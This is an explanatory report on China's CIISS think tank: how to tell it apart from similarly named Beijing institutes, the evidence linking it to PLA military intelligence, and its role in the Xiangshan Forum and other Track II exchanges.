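# The China Institute for International Strategic Studies and Its Part in Talks on Military AI

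## What is CIISS, and which similarly named bodies is it not?

The China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS, 中国国际战略学会) is a think tank in Beijing that studies international security and holds exchanges with foreign military officers and scholars. It calls itself non-governmental, but outside analysts link it to the intelligence service of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Foreigners probably know it best as a co-host of the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a defence and security conference that began in 2006.

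Foreign experts who want to discuss military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) with China need to know whom they are meeting, but CIISS is easy to confuse with at least four other Beijing bodies whose English names use the same few words. One of them, a centre at Tsinghua University abbreviated as CISS, runs a dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington.

Talks of this kind are called Track II or Track 1.5. Track II talks are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials from different countries, none of whom can commit a government. Track 1.5 talks are semi-official because serving officials take part alongside the outside experts. David Shambaugh, in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002), described how Beijing had learned to use Track II meetings to float policy ideas and gauge how foreigners might react. Think-tank staff also reported what they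 heard to officials and occasionally carried messages that officials could not deliver themselves. The ministry or department behind a Chinese institute therefore matters, since it presumably receives the institute's reports on the talks.

### CIISS's account of itself

CIISS is one of two Chinese partners in the Challenges Forum, an international network on peacekeeping. The other is the Peacekeeping Office of the Ministry of National Defence. On the network's page about the two, *China*, CIISS describes itself as a "national non-governmental academic organization" founded in October 1979. Its highest body is a council, which elects a chairman and vice-chairmen to run the institute's work. CIISS aims to study the international strategic situation, global security, and world political, economic and regional questions, and to keep up contacts with research institutions and public figures in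 China and abroad. It also aims to advise and do research for "relevant departments" of the government and the military, as well as for companies, and offers to "serve as their think tank".

That last aim weakens the description "non-governmental", since CIISS by its own account works for the Chinese military, whatever its legal form. The label would not mean much independence in any case. Shambaugh explains that every Chinese think tank needs a sponsoring organ (*guakao danwei*), and he knew of only one international relations institute that might sit outside the hierarchy of a ministry, a party department or the PLA. His survey is more than twenty years old, but the state has kept its control over think tanks since then. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a 2024 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, describes the rules Beijing imposes on think tanks and how those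 rules limit what they do overseas.

On Think Tanks, an international database of policy institutes, lists CIISS as "Independent" and non-profit, gives its founding year as 1979, and rates its own data as authenticated. The only source it gives for the entry is CIISS's website, so the entry repeats what CIISS says about itself and is not separate evidence of its independence or founding year.

It is unclear whether CIISS has always had its present name. Older literature refers to a Beijing Institute for International Strategic Studies, which may well be the same body, but neither CIISS's description of itself nor the directory gives an earlier name. If the name did change, it had changed by 2000. FAS's *Assessment Institutions*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of an appendix to a book that the American defence analyst Michael Pillsbury published that year, already uses "China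 Institute of International Strategic Studies".

Pillsbury writes "of" where CIISS itself uses "for", but the difference is not significant. English-language writers use both, and some write "Chinese Institute". The Chinese name varies less. Its last two characters, 学会 (*xuehui*), mean a learned society, so a literal translation would be roughly "China Society for International Strategy", which would be harder to confuse with many of the similarly named bodies.

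### The neighbours

The closest of them is the China Foundation for International Strategic Studies (CFISS), which older sources call FISS. Shambaugh dates it to June 1989 and quotes its brochure, which describes it as independent, non-profit, approved by the People's Bank of China and registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. He did not believe it was independent. He judged that CFISS had strong ties from the start to the Second Department, which was the military intelligence department of the PLA General Staff until a reform in January 2016. Many CFISS staff were active-duty colonels and senior colonels.

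Shambaugh tied CIISS to the same department as CFISS, in a footnote that warns readers not to confuse the two. It is therefore wrong to distinguish CFISS as "the civilian one", though Shambaugh did see a difference of degree. He called CIISS entirely a military organ, so he left it out of his survey of civilian institutes and pointed readers to a companion article in the same journal issue, Bates Gill and James Mulvenon's *Chinese Military-Related Think Tanks and Research Institutions* (2002). He included CFISS, which had put retired diplomats and civilians on its advisory council and was funded partly by contract research for private companies, the PLA and the Foreign Ministry. Despite the word "foundation" in its name, CFISS does not seem to have given grants.

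Pillsbury gave a similar account in *China's Research Institutes*, a guide he prepared in October 2001 for the US-China Commission, which advises the US Congress. He wrote that diplomats and officers, on leave or retired, had founded CFISS together, and that its links to both the Foreign Ministry and military intelligence let it take positions that other institutes avoided. His example is a 1995 book, *Can Taiwan Become Independent?*, which other publishers had turned down as too controversial. CIISS certainly had a journal, the quarterly *International Strategic Studies*, published in Chinese and English. This would help distinguish it from CFISS if the sources agreed, but Pillsbury credits CFISS with a journal too, while Shambaugh found only occasional monographs.

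The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) is easier to distinguish from CIISS, at least on paper, because it belongs to the Foreign Ministry. Mao Zedong ordered its creation in 1956, after his advisers had failed to foresee the upheavals in Poland and Hungary. Diplomats rotate through its staff. According to Shambaugh, the ministry treated it around 2002 as China's main organ for Track II exchanges. It also houses the Chinese committee of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a regional Track II forum. Shambaugh relates that when the ministry reopened the institute in 1973, after the Cultural Revolution, it gave the institute a new name so that people wouldn't confuse it with the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, another separate body.

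The remaining two belong to universities. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) is the youngest of the group and the one with the AI dialogue. Peking University has an Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS), which shares its abbreviation with the better-known International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. *About IISS* (IISS, Peking University, 2023) traces the institute to a centre that opened in May 2007 and became an institute in October 2013, under the university's School of International Studies. The earlier centre used a different abbreviation. *China's International Strategic Studies* (IISS, Peking University, 2007), a notice of a symposium in October 2007, places the event "at CISS". In a text from before 2013, "CISS" can therefore correctly refer to a body at Peking University.

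| Body | Chinese name | Founded | Parent | Best-known dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIISS | 中国国际战略学会 | 1979 | None by its own account; PLA military intelligence according to outside analysts | Beijing Xiangshan Forum (co-host) |
| CFISS | 中国国际战略研究基金会 | 1989 | None by its own account; ties to PLA military intelligence according to outside analysts | Stanford-Harvard Preventive Defense Initiative (Chinese counterpart, around 2002) |
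| CIIS | 中国国际问题研究院 | 1956 | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (Chinese committee) |
| Tsinghua CISS | 清华大学战略与安全研究中心 | 2018 | Tsinghua University | Track II dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution |
| Peking University's IISS | 北京大学国际战略研究院 | 2013 (as a centre, 2007) | School of International Studies, Peking University | North Pavilion Dialogue (北阁对话) |

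Peking University's IISS has ties to the military, although the university owns it. The institute lists the PLA's National Defense University and Academy of Military Science among the bodies it advises.

### How one letter can move a dialogue

Even careful writers get these abbreviations wrong. Menegazzi's *Chinese Military Think Tanks* (2015), an article for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, correctly lists CIISS and CFISS as separate military think tanks. It later names the China Institute of International Studies as the Foreign Ministry's main think tank, but in the next paragraph calls it "the MFA's CISS" (MFA being the Ministry of Foreign Affairs) when mentioning a member of its staff, Colonel Teng Jianqun, a former navy officer who had also worked at the Academy of Military Science. "CISS" is a typo for CIIS, and only the word "MFA's" makes clear which institute is meant.

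Without that word, as in a search result or a hurried note, the reader sees a PLA colonel at "CISS" in an article about military think tanks. The reader would naturally guess that "CISS" is a misspelling of CIISS, which the article does list. That reader would then have false evidence about who works at CIISS, and would take "CISS" to mean the military institute in other sources too. On reading about the AI dialogue between Brookings and "CISS", the same reader would mistake a university centre's Track II project for an exchange with an institute that analysts link to military intelligence, and would credit CIISS with another body's work on AI. This sequence is hypothetical, but a sensible person could make each mistake in it. The reverse confusion is also possible, and would attribute CIISS's intelligence ties to scholars at Tsinghua.

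Menegazzi's slip is not isolated. Pillsbury's 2001 guide correctly lists CIIS among the civilian institutes and CIISS among those affiliated with the PLA, but the CIISS entry itself uses "CIIS" four times. One of those sentences presents the retired military attachés "at the CIIS" as a source of insight into the assessments of PLA intelligence. Read literally, it places them at the Foreign Ministry's institute. The corresponding sentence in his book from the year before has "CIISS". The mistake is easy to prove here because both versions survive, whereas usually there is only one.

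The best way to avoid confusing CIISS with similarly named bodies is to search for its full Chinese name, 中国国际战略学会. The shorter string 国际战略研究 ("international strategic studies") is ambiguous because it is the title of CIISS's quarterly and also part of the names of both CFISS and Peking University's IISS. The Foreign Ministry's institute is easy to distinguish because its name contains 国际问题 ("international issues") and no word for strategy. Texts from before July 2014 end that name in 研究所 instead of 研究院 because the same institute then had a different rank.

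When a source gives only an English name, the parent body is usually enough to identify the institute. If the source mentions Tsinghua, Peking University or the Foreign Ministry, the organiser was not CIISS. The participants' names can also help. Da Wei directs Tsinghua CISS, and Xiao Qian is one of its deputy directors and also vice dean of the university's institute for the international governance of AI, according to the CISS staff list. The On Think Tanks directory lists Chen Guangjun as the leader of CIISS from 2021 to 2023.

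Names of people are the weakest of these checks, however, because the same experts are linked to several institutions. Zhang Tuosheng of CFISS is on Tsinghua CISS's list of outside scholars, and so is Yao Yunzhu of the China Association for Military Science, which hosts the Xiangshan Forum together with CIISS. The annual review for 2019 from IISS, Peking University, *回顾2019·展望2020*, lists Zhang as a member of the institute's council. It also lists Chen Xiaogong, a retired air force lieutenant general who became head of the General Staff's intelligence department in 2006, according to his profile from the institute. Pillsbury's book cites a CIISS author named Chen Xiaogong, very likely the same man. His presence at a meeting would be little evidence of who had organised it unless the programme also gave the affiliation under which he came. If a source gives only a four-letter abbreviation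 and a list of such names, it is best to leave the dialogue unassigned.

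## How strong is the evidence that CIISS belongs to Chinese military intelligence?

CIISS very probably belongs to Chinese military intelligence, or did for most of its history. The analysts who say so quote no Chinese document that establishes it, so the case depends on the careers of the institute's chairmen, a little information about its staff, and how far one trusts the analysts. The separate claims that CIISS gathers intelligence from foreign visitors and that it tries to shape foreign opinion are both plausible, but most of the evidence for them concerns Chinese think tanks in general.

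### The Second Department and its successor

In *Beyond Spy vs. Spy*, a 2012 article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Peter Mattis lists the Second Department's work as foreign intelligence, the defence attaché system, imagery intelligence and tactical reconnaissance. Defence attachés are officers posted openly to their country's embassies to deal with foreign armed forces. The department also ran secret agents, and the Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Espionage Against Taiwan (Part II)* places it at the forefront of that work. In his 2001 guide for the US-China Commission, Pillsbury reported an estimate from an interview that the department had as many as 2,000 analysts and professional staff.

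The reform of January 2016 replaced the General Staff Department with a Joint Staff Department under the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the PLA. The PLA did not announce what would happen to intelligence. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Modernizing Military Intelligence* (2016), Mattis and Elsa Kania used press reports, personnel transfers and unit addresses to work out what had changed. They concluded that the Joint Staff's new Intelligence Bureau was most likely the Second Department renamed. The Joint Staff seemed to have kept strategic analysis, human sources and the PLA's foreign relations, while the spy satellites and most signals intelligence went to a new Strategic Support Force. Beijing has since broken up that force, as the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) notes.

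Outsiders disagree about who first led the Intelligence Bureau. Mattis and Kania, relying on unofficial sources, name Major General Chen Youyi. Others suspect it was Xu Youming, based on a Beijing municipal press release about a tree-planting event. The lack of public information about the bureau helps explain why nobody has produced an organisation chart that includes CIISS.

### The chairmen

The best evidence is the list of people who have chaired CIISS, although the list has gaps.

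| Chairman | Time as chairman | Military posts before or during it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Xiuquan | From October 1979 (probable) | Deputy chief of the General Staff, appointed 1975 |
| Xu Xin | Before Xiong; dates unclear | General; posts unclear |
| Xiong Guangkai | In office by October 2001; end date unclear | Director of the Second Department, 1988–1992; deputy chief of the General Staff until December 2005 |
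| Sun Jianguo | In office in late 2016 | Deputy chief of the General Staff, then of the Joint Staff, 2009–2017 |
| Chen Guangjun | At least 2021–2023 | Unclear |

Wu was probably the first chairman. According to the usual account of his life, he became founding chairman of the Beijing Institute for International Strategic Studies in October 1979, and the institute was renamed CIISS in October 1992. CIISS also dates its own founding to October 1979. The renaming would explain the older name, but the account cites no source for it. Wu had been China's ambassador to Yugoslavia and a vice-minister in the party's International Department, so he was a natural choice to head an institute that would receive foreigners.

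Xiong's career is the most direct link between CIISS and military intelligence. He joined the PLA in 1956 and served as a defence attaché in East and West Germany. He became deputy director of the Second Department, the PLA's military intelligence arm, in 1984 and its director in 1988. After 1992 he rose to assistant chief and then deputy chief of the General Staff, where he oversaw intelligence and foreign affairs. Mattis and Kania date his promotion to deputy chief to 1998, while other accounts say 1996. Pillsbury names him as chairman of CIISS in October 2001, when he was still deputy chief and supervised his old department.

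The author's note in Xiong's own book on international relations and national security, *国际关系与国家安全 (English Edition)*, confirms part of this. It describes him as a former deputy chief of the General Staff and former chairman of CIISS, but omits his years as director of the Second Department. According to the note, he also supervised doctoral students at a PLA institute of international relations, apparently the Nanjing school that Mattis and Kania list among the usual sources of recruits for military intelligence.

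Mattis and Kania treat Xiong as a turning point for the service. Earlier directors had done intelligence work in wartime, but Xiong was an attaché with a general knowledge of foreign affairs. Only one of the seven directors from Xiong onwards had combat or operational experience. Xiong was also close to Jiang Zemin, then China's leader. Mattis and Kania cite a 1998 newspaper report that Jiang tried to install him at the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. They also repeat rumours, without further evidence, that he used the PLA's eavesdropping to spy on its own generals for Jiang's benefit.

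Admiral Sun Jianguo held the same pair of jobs as Xiong in late 2016, as deputy chief for intelligence and foreign affairs and president of CIISS. Mattis and Kania call the CIISS presidency "a position with some authority in the military intelligence community". Sun was a submariner by training, and they note that the deputy chiefs after Xiong all came from operational backgrounds. The top post at CIISS therefore seems to have come with the deputy chief's job, whatever the holder's personal interests or earlier career. The description "run by intelligence officers" is accurate for Xiong's time but too loose for Sun's, because Sun was an operational officer who supervised intelligence.

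The deputy chief who oversaw intelligence also oversaw the PLA's foreign relations, and an institute that receives foreign officers could fall under either role. The list of chairmen is therefore not enough to show that CIISS belongs to military intelligence.

The list also provides little evidence about the present. On Think Tanks names Chen Guangjun as leader for 2021 through 2023, with no military post beside his name. It is unclear whether he had any role in intelligence or still chairs CIISS in late 2026, so the evidence from leadership effectively ends with Sun.

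### The staff

Pillsbury wrote that retired military attachés and civilians worked at CIISS, but gave no names or numbers. Since the Second Department ran the attaché system, a retired attaché would normally have worked for that department. However, retired attachés speak foreign languages and know foreign officers, so any institute doing this kind of work would want to hire them.

Chen Xiaogong is stronger evidence, because he probably wrote for CIISS before he became intelligence chief. He is also the only director since Xiong whom Mattis and Kania credit with combat or operational experience, which makes him harder to dismiss as just a military scholar.

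Other people with a CIISS title have no visible connection to intelligence. According to a conference biography from the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, a Senior Colonel Chen spent his research career at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and was also an adviser to CIISS. That shows a tie to the military, but not specifically to intelligence. Menegazzi also cautions against reading much into rank, because most of the "officers" whom Chinese military think tanks send to conferences are academics who work for the PLA, and many have never served on active duty.

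### What the analysts say, and how they know

Pillsbury made the plainest early statement, calling CIISS "an important public research institution subordinate to the General Staff's Second Department". He cited no source for this, though he cited interviews for his description of the department. The 2001 guide also reuses his earlier work. The copy of his book's appendix at FAS has nearly the same text on another institute, the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, but says it has about 500 analysts, while the guide says 150. The two documents should therefore count as one source.

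Shambaugh seems to be a second, independent source. He connects CIISS to the Second Department twice, in his footnote about the confusion with CFISS and in a passage on journals. He cites neither Pillsbury nor anyone else for this. His survey as a whole drew on his own dealings with the institutes, which went back to 1983, and on a Chinese catalogue of them published in 2000. That is a respectable basis, but it doesn't show how he knew this particular fact. He left the subject of CIISS to Gill and Mulvenon, who write in the abstract of *Chinese Military-Related Think Tanks and Research Institutions* that the PLA's institutes as a group perform "intelligence, exchange and research functions".

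The best-known recent statement is in Mattis's *China's 'Three Warfares' in Perspective* (2018), an essay for the website War on the Rocks. He writes that the Intelligence Bureau "controls several think tanks", names CIISS and CFISS, and says that the bureau uses them for research and for contact with foreign analysts. He gives no source. Mattis had worked in the US government and written a reference guide to the PLA, so he may well have had good grounds, but readers can't check them. He may also have repeated the older finding, reasonably assuming that the bureau inherited the Second Department's institutes along with its staff.

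He mistakenly adds an "and" to the institute's name, calling it the "China Institute for International and Strategic Studies". His 2016 article with Kania makes the same mistake, and later reference works repeat his 2018 sentence almost word for word, including the extra "and", without adding anything to it. All these statements seem to rest on three people with some claim to independent knowledge, Pillsbury, Shambaugh and Mattis, and only Mattis wrote after the 2016 reform.

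All three agree, though, and they fit the chairmen's careers. Xiong and Sun could have chaired CIISS as the PLA's senior diplomats, but two specialists who knew these institutes well both named the Second Department around 2001, which is hard to explain if CIISS was tied to the PLA only through foreign relations. CIISS was almost certainly subordinate to military intelligence in that period. That remains the best guess for the years since Sun left the Joint Staff in 2017, mainly because nobody has reported a change.

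### Gathering information and shaping opinion

A think tank that belongs to an intelligence service may only write papers from newspapers, so whether CIISS collects information from its visitors needs separate evidence. The best evidence concerns other institutes. Shambaugh relates that he gave a talk at a research centre of the Xinhua news agency and visited the Centre for Peace and Development Studies the next day. The staff there, who have ties to the PLA's political department and the Ministry of State Security through their centre, already had a full typed record of his lecture, stamped with an instruction to protect it carefully. If that record could pass between rival bureaucracies overnight, information from a conversation at CIISS presumably reached its own parent department at least as easily.

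Writing up a guest's remarks is very different from recruiting the guest. Mattis warned in 2012 that the term "Chinese intelligence" becomes nearly meaningless when applied to everyone who collects information for China. The espionage cases he described there, such as that of the Pentagon official Gregg Bergersen, involved a professional intelligence officer and paid sources who knew what they were part of. None of the cases, as he describes them, involved CIISS. In his 2018 essay, Mattis says that the Intelligence Bureau has used "academic fronts for operational purposes", which he thinks points to a wider network that the bureau could use for covert influence. He does not say that CIISS is one of those fronts, and the fact that this sentence directly follows one naming the institute is not enough reason to infer it.

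CIISS gives China a place to present its views. In May 2026 it co-hosted a preparatory meeting of the Xiangshan Forum for more than 120 officials, experts and journalists, according to China Daily's *2026 Beijing Xiangshan Forum Navigator Meeting opens in Beijing* (2026). This is open persuasion, since foreigners who attend know who invited them. Shambaugh, writing about Chinese think tanks as a group, said their staff also try to influence foreign governments through specialists they know from those countries. He insisted, however, that readers shouldn't dismiss the institutes as propaganda outlets, because they do serious research.

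CIISS would not be the obvious choice for a covert campaign. Mattis assigns the main role in the PLA's political warfare to the Liaison Bureau of the Political Work Department, which has its own network of cultural exchange bodies. He also considers the PLA's foreign influence work small compared with that of the party and state. A hidden influence operation could still be run through CIISS, but these sources don't describe one.

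### Whether it is worth talking to

The worry about a platform like this is that a foreign expert arrives expecting a discussion among scholars, while the hosts may be reporting to a service that also recruits agents. The hosts can learn what the visitor's government is thinking, which colleagues disagree, and who might be worth meeting again. The visitor, who often has no comparable training, may learn much less about the hosts.

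Pillsbury saw the same facts as a reason to visit CIISS. Few foreigners could meet PLA leaders, and the General Staff did not admit foreign visitors, so CIISS offered a "window" on what the General Staff and military intelligence were thinking. Shambaugh made a similar case for reading its journal, one of four that he said together gave excellent insight into analysis in China's civilian and military intelligence communities. As evidence, he cited the harsh criticism of the United States in China's defence white paper of 2000, which surprised many analysts even though civilian and military think tanks had published the details in their journals over the previous year.

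That argument was stronger in 2001 than it is now. Menegazzi expected Xi Jinping's think-tank policy, which demanded political loyalty, to keep PLA researchers from speaking freely in public. This would make them less useful to Western officials and academics, who learn less from researchers if they can only repeat what the newspapers have printed.

CIISS did at least have a short route to the leadership. Mattis (2015) explains in *The PLA Puzzle in Chinese Politics* that the deputy chief for intelligence sat on the party's Foreign Affairs Leading Small Group, which steered foreign policy. In his view, this officer was the only person in the government who could assess foreign events using every kind of source. When Xiong or Sun chaired CIISS, a report on a meeting there had to pass through only one man to reach that group. Outsiders don't know whether such reports reached the group or made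 any difference. Chen Guangjun's military post is unclear, so it is uncertain whether that route exists today.

It is harder to know whether people at CIISS speak for the leadership. If think-tank staff carry official messages only occasionally, as Shambaugh reported, a visitor can't assume that any given remark is one. Menegazzi notes that Western analysts disagree about how far PLA academics represent the PLA. Even when the speaker is very senior, the answer can be unclear. In 1995 Xiong told the American diplomat Chas Freeman that the United States would not threaten China with nuclear weapons again, because it cared more about Los Angeles than Taipei. The press widely quoted this as a threat to destroy Los Angeles. Freeman later explained that Xiong was talking about deterring an American nuclear attack, and that the remark fitted China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

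Foreign experts would do best to assume that the General Staff's successors will read whatever they say at CIISS. The answers they get from their Chinese counterparts deserve less weight. Those answers are the views of well-informed people who have to be careful, unless the speaker holds a senior post or says outright that a message comes from superiors.

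## How does CIISS deal with foreign officers and experts?

CIISS co-hosts the Beijing Xiangshan Forum. It also receives small groups of experts in Beijing, sends delegations abroad and belongs to a peacekeeping network, but little of this other work is publicly documented. The exchange that drew the sharpest criticism was the Sanya Initiative, between retired American and Chinese generals. CIISS's chairman headed it for two meetings, but it was not really a CIISS project.

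### The Beijing Xiangshan Forum

The China Association for Military Science (CAMS), which belongs to the PLA's Academy of Military Science, started the forum in 2006 as a Track II meeting. Only 24 foreign representatives from 14 countries attended, according to the PLA's newspaper, 解放军报 (2018). The forum met every two years for its first four rounds.

The fifth forum, in November 2014, was bigger and more official. CAMS still held it alone, according to China Daily's *NO.9 Xiangshan Forum was upgraded to a track-1.5 event* (2014), but 47 countries sent official delegations and more than 300 people took part. The forum was meant to be annual from then on. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted that the Ministry of National Defence backed the event. It thought the new format was designed to emulate, and perhaps undermine, the Shangri-La Dialogue, the defence conference that London's International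 Institute for Strategic Studies holds in Singapore.

CIISS became co-host of the forum in 2015. The Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank that sent a lieutenant general to the sixth forum, lists it as a sponsor alongside CAMS. Fourteen countries that had sent no official delegation the year before sent one in 2015, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. There is no evidence that CIISS had anything to do with the invitations, although it has contacts among foreign officers.

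Little is known about how the forum's two hosts, CIISS and CAMS, divide the work. The organisers whose affiliations are public come from the CAMS side. He Lei of the Academy of Military Science has twice been the forum's secretary-general, according to *记者现场感受北京香山论坛越来越大的影响力* by the Global Times reporter 郭媛丹, and Yao Yunzhu of CAMS is a senior adviser. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, names Senior Colonel Zhao Xiaozhuo as head of the secretariat office in 2018 but does not link the post to either host. CIISS has employed former attachés, so it may supply foreign contacts, but it may also contribute little beyond its name.

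Neither host is likely to decide alone which armed forces to invite. The US-China Commission says in *China's Relations with Foreign Militaries* (2023) that the Office for International Military Cooperation, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission, is the main body coordinating these relations.

### The 13th forum, September 2026

The forum marked its twentieth anniversary on 15–17 September 2026. *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (Feng and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, put attendance at around 2,000 people from more than 100 countries, regions and international organisations. China Daily's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum welcomes nearly 100 delegations* (2026) cites the defence ministry's spokesman for the number of official delegations, which was nearly 100. They included more than 60 people ranked minister, chief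 of the general staff or higher, up from just over 40 in 2025.

The first day was mainly for experts, about 200 of whom joined officials and officers for sessions on China's relations with Japan and the United States, the South China Sea and the Middle East, according to Feng and Shen (2026) in *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*. In one public interview, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, discussed China–US relations with David Finkelstein of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. The forum formally opened on the second day with a speech by the defence minister, Dong Jun.

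There were four plenary sessions, whose subjects the defence ministry had announced in August in 国防部网's *第十三届北京香山论坛将在北京国际会议中心举行* (2026):

- international order and strategic stability
- local conflicts and how to end them
- stability and risk in the Asia-Pacific
- the role of developing countries

The eight parallel sessions covered narrower subjects, including relations between major powers, the safety of sea lanes, security in space, and the risks of using emerging technologies for military purposes. A separate forum on peace and security in Africa took place at the same time.

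Xinhua's *China keeps dialogue open among parties at Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2026) also mentions eight closed-door seminars, which may be the parallel sessions under another name, since there were eight of those too. Jean Christophe Baron von Pfetten, who chairs a British institute, told Xinhua that Ukrainians and Russians had sat at the same table in a closed-door seminar in 2025. In 2026 Russian and Ukrainian representatives appeared on the same panel, and Feng and Li saw Iranians and Americans attend the same discussion, although their countries had been in open conflict that year.

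The American delegation attracted attention because it was more senior than the year before. *香山论坛美方代表级别变化，释放什么信号？* (2026), an editorial on the Global Times' Chinese website, 环球网, reported that the Pentagon's principal director for China led the delegation. In 2025 Washington had sent only its defence attaché in Beijing, according to the news summary site Particle.news. The editorial welcomed the change but admitted that the rank was within past practice. The United States had sent a deputy assistant secretary of defence, a more senior post, in both 2019 and 2024.

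These delegations matter partly because governments can do other business around the forum. In 2024 the U.S. Department of War announced that Michael Chase, the deputy assistant secretary, would lead its delegation and also take part in the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular official meeting between the two militaries. The two defence establishments hold those talks, so CIISS can't take credit for them. Xinhua's report from the last day of the 2026 forum mentions no agreement or joint document. Yao told the agency that exchanges might not bring immediate results but that the empathy they built over time was a foundation for lasting relationships, a claim that is hard to verify.

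### Is the forum a propaganda exercise?

Some foreign analysts think the forum exists mainly to spread Beijing's message. China Brief's *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy* (2019) calls it a prominent part of China's security propaganda for foreign audiences. At the ninth forum the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, attacked an unnamed country, plainly the United States, for inciting revolutions and relying on a "big stick policy". Chinese newspapers then filled their coverage with comments from foreign guests who agreed. The article also describes CIISS as affiliated with the Foreign Ministry, presumably confusing it with CIIS.

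Chinese media insisted that Beijing was "not organizing an anti-U.S. forum". An official at the conference argued that many non-Western countries could not voice their complaints at Western-dominated meetings in Munich and Singapore and had finally found a fair platform. In 2026, Wu Shicun, who heads a Chinese institute on maritime affairs, told Feng and Shen that even the defence minister of a small developing country got to speak at the conference. The chance to be heard is a real attraction for such countries, whatever Beijing's motives.

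The charge of propaganda fits the official speeches and press coverage better than the discussions. In 2015 Gary Roughead, a former head of the US Navy, told the forum that China's new runways and harbours in the South China Sea raised legitimate concerns, and that he saw no "influx of tourists" there. The commander of Malaysia's armed forces complained of "unwarranted provocation" by China, although his government had usually been cautious on the subject. In 2023 the American scholar Michael Swaine said China's growth had made the region's future uncertain. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, replied that his logic confused Chinese people because it seemed to mean that the region would be fine if China stayed poor. The Chinese-language Global Times, 环球时报, printed the exchange but ended its account with Fu's remarks.

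In *Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2026), an article for the United Service Institution of India, Nimbalkar contrasts the forum's hosts, CAMS and CIISS, with the independent institute behind the Shangri-La Dialogue. She argues that the hosts' closeness to the PLA gives the forum a "seamless pipeline" from dialogue to policy. She may be right, but she offers no case in which something said at the forum changed a Chinese policy. She also treats the preparatory meeting in May 2026 as if it were the forum itself.

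### American visitors to CIISS

The best public record of an American exchange at CIISS concerns a visit by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, in late September 2023. The Stimson Center (2023) arranged meetings with senior military figures at CIISS and further meetings at an economics institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Lanxin Xiang, a Stimson fellow, helped organize the dialogues and brought in the Chinese participants, so CIISS may have provided little more than the venue and some of the attendees.

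Nearly all the Chinese participants at the two venues were former officials. They included former defence attachés to the United States, Russia and Ethiopia, a former director of the PLA's "Cyber-command Department", a former head of naval armaments and a former deputy director of the party's foreign affairs office. Stimson does not say who attended which venue or identify anyone as a CIISS employee.

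Participants at CIISS worried that hostility to the other country was becoming institutionalised in both governments, with each side's military strategy treating the other as a major challenge. The Chinese also said Washington seemed to be shifting its position on Taiwan. Elsewhere in the talks, people from both countries feared that the war in Ukraine might escalate, particularly to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Stimson published a summary that November and reported no joint proposal.

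There must have been many more such meetings. Gill and Mulvenon wrote in 2002 that CIISS regularly interacted with foreign experts at home and abroad, in a passage quoted by The Taiwan Link's *Sanya Initiative* (2009), a critical blog post. But a long-running dialogue with Americans may involve a similar Chinese institute instead of CIISS. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, for example, held the 15th round of its Track II dialogue on strategic security with CFISS in Guizhou in October 2025.

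### The Sanya Initiative

Retired admiral Bill Owens, a former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, launched the Sanya Initiative in 2008 with the China Association for International Friendly Contact (CAIFC). It was meant to let retired generals talk more frankly than serving ones could, especially about Taiwan. Both governments approved the first meeting and business interests paid for it, according to China Economic Review's *US, Chinese retired military officials meet* (2008), which summarised a Financial Times report.

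CAIFC has been the Chinese organiser throughout, whereas the link to CIISS runs through one man and ends early.

| Meeting | Place | Leader of the Chinese group | Chinese organiser or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Hainan | Xiong Guangkai, chairman of CIISS | CAIFC |
| October 2009 | Honolulu, then New York and Washington | Xiong Guangkai, chairman of CIISS | CAIFC |
| 2010 | Beijing | Unclear | CAIFC as sponsor; serving PLA generals as hosts |
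| June 2012 | Annapolis and Washington | Li Qianyuan, former regional commander | CAIFC |
| December 2012 | Beijing | Unclear | CAIFC |
| October 2018 | Beijing | Unclear | CAIFC |
| November 2023 | Beijing | Unclear | CAIFC |

Xiong was chairman of CIISS when he led the first two delegations, but there is no evidence that the institute organised, hosted or paid for either meeting. He was also a former deputy chief of the General Staff, which made him a natural match for Owens by rank. Owens later said that Xiong was not involved after the second meeting. EastWest Institute's *Fostering U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* does not list Xiong among the principal delegates for June 2012.

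American analysts tie CAIFC to the liaison department of the PLA's old General Political Department, which handled propaganda aimed at foreign armies. CAIFC is not a branch of CIISS or of military intelligence, so writers who call Sanya a CIISS dialogue are confusing two parts of the PLA.

At the first meeting, five Chinese and four American officers talked for two days about Taiwan, weapons in space and US policy, with a fishing trip in between. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the Chinese suggested delaying a forthcoming Pentagon report on the PLA and asked the Americans to support repealing a law that restricts contacts between the two militaries. The Americans planned opinion articles to counter current writing on China's military and named Bill Gertz, a reporter at The Washington Times, so the newspaper had a stake in the story.

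In 2009 the Chinese group met the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. After EastWest, a New York institute, joined as American coordinator in 2012, the talks covered North Korea, the South China Sea, arms sales to Taiwan and American battle plans. EastWest Institute's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2012) reports that four retired American officers met two newly appointed members of the Central Military Commission in December 2012. Such meetings with senior officials are the initiative's clearest result. Stimson Center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024) says that the center later took over from EastWest and ran the 12th meeting under a new name, the US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue.

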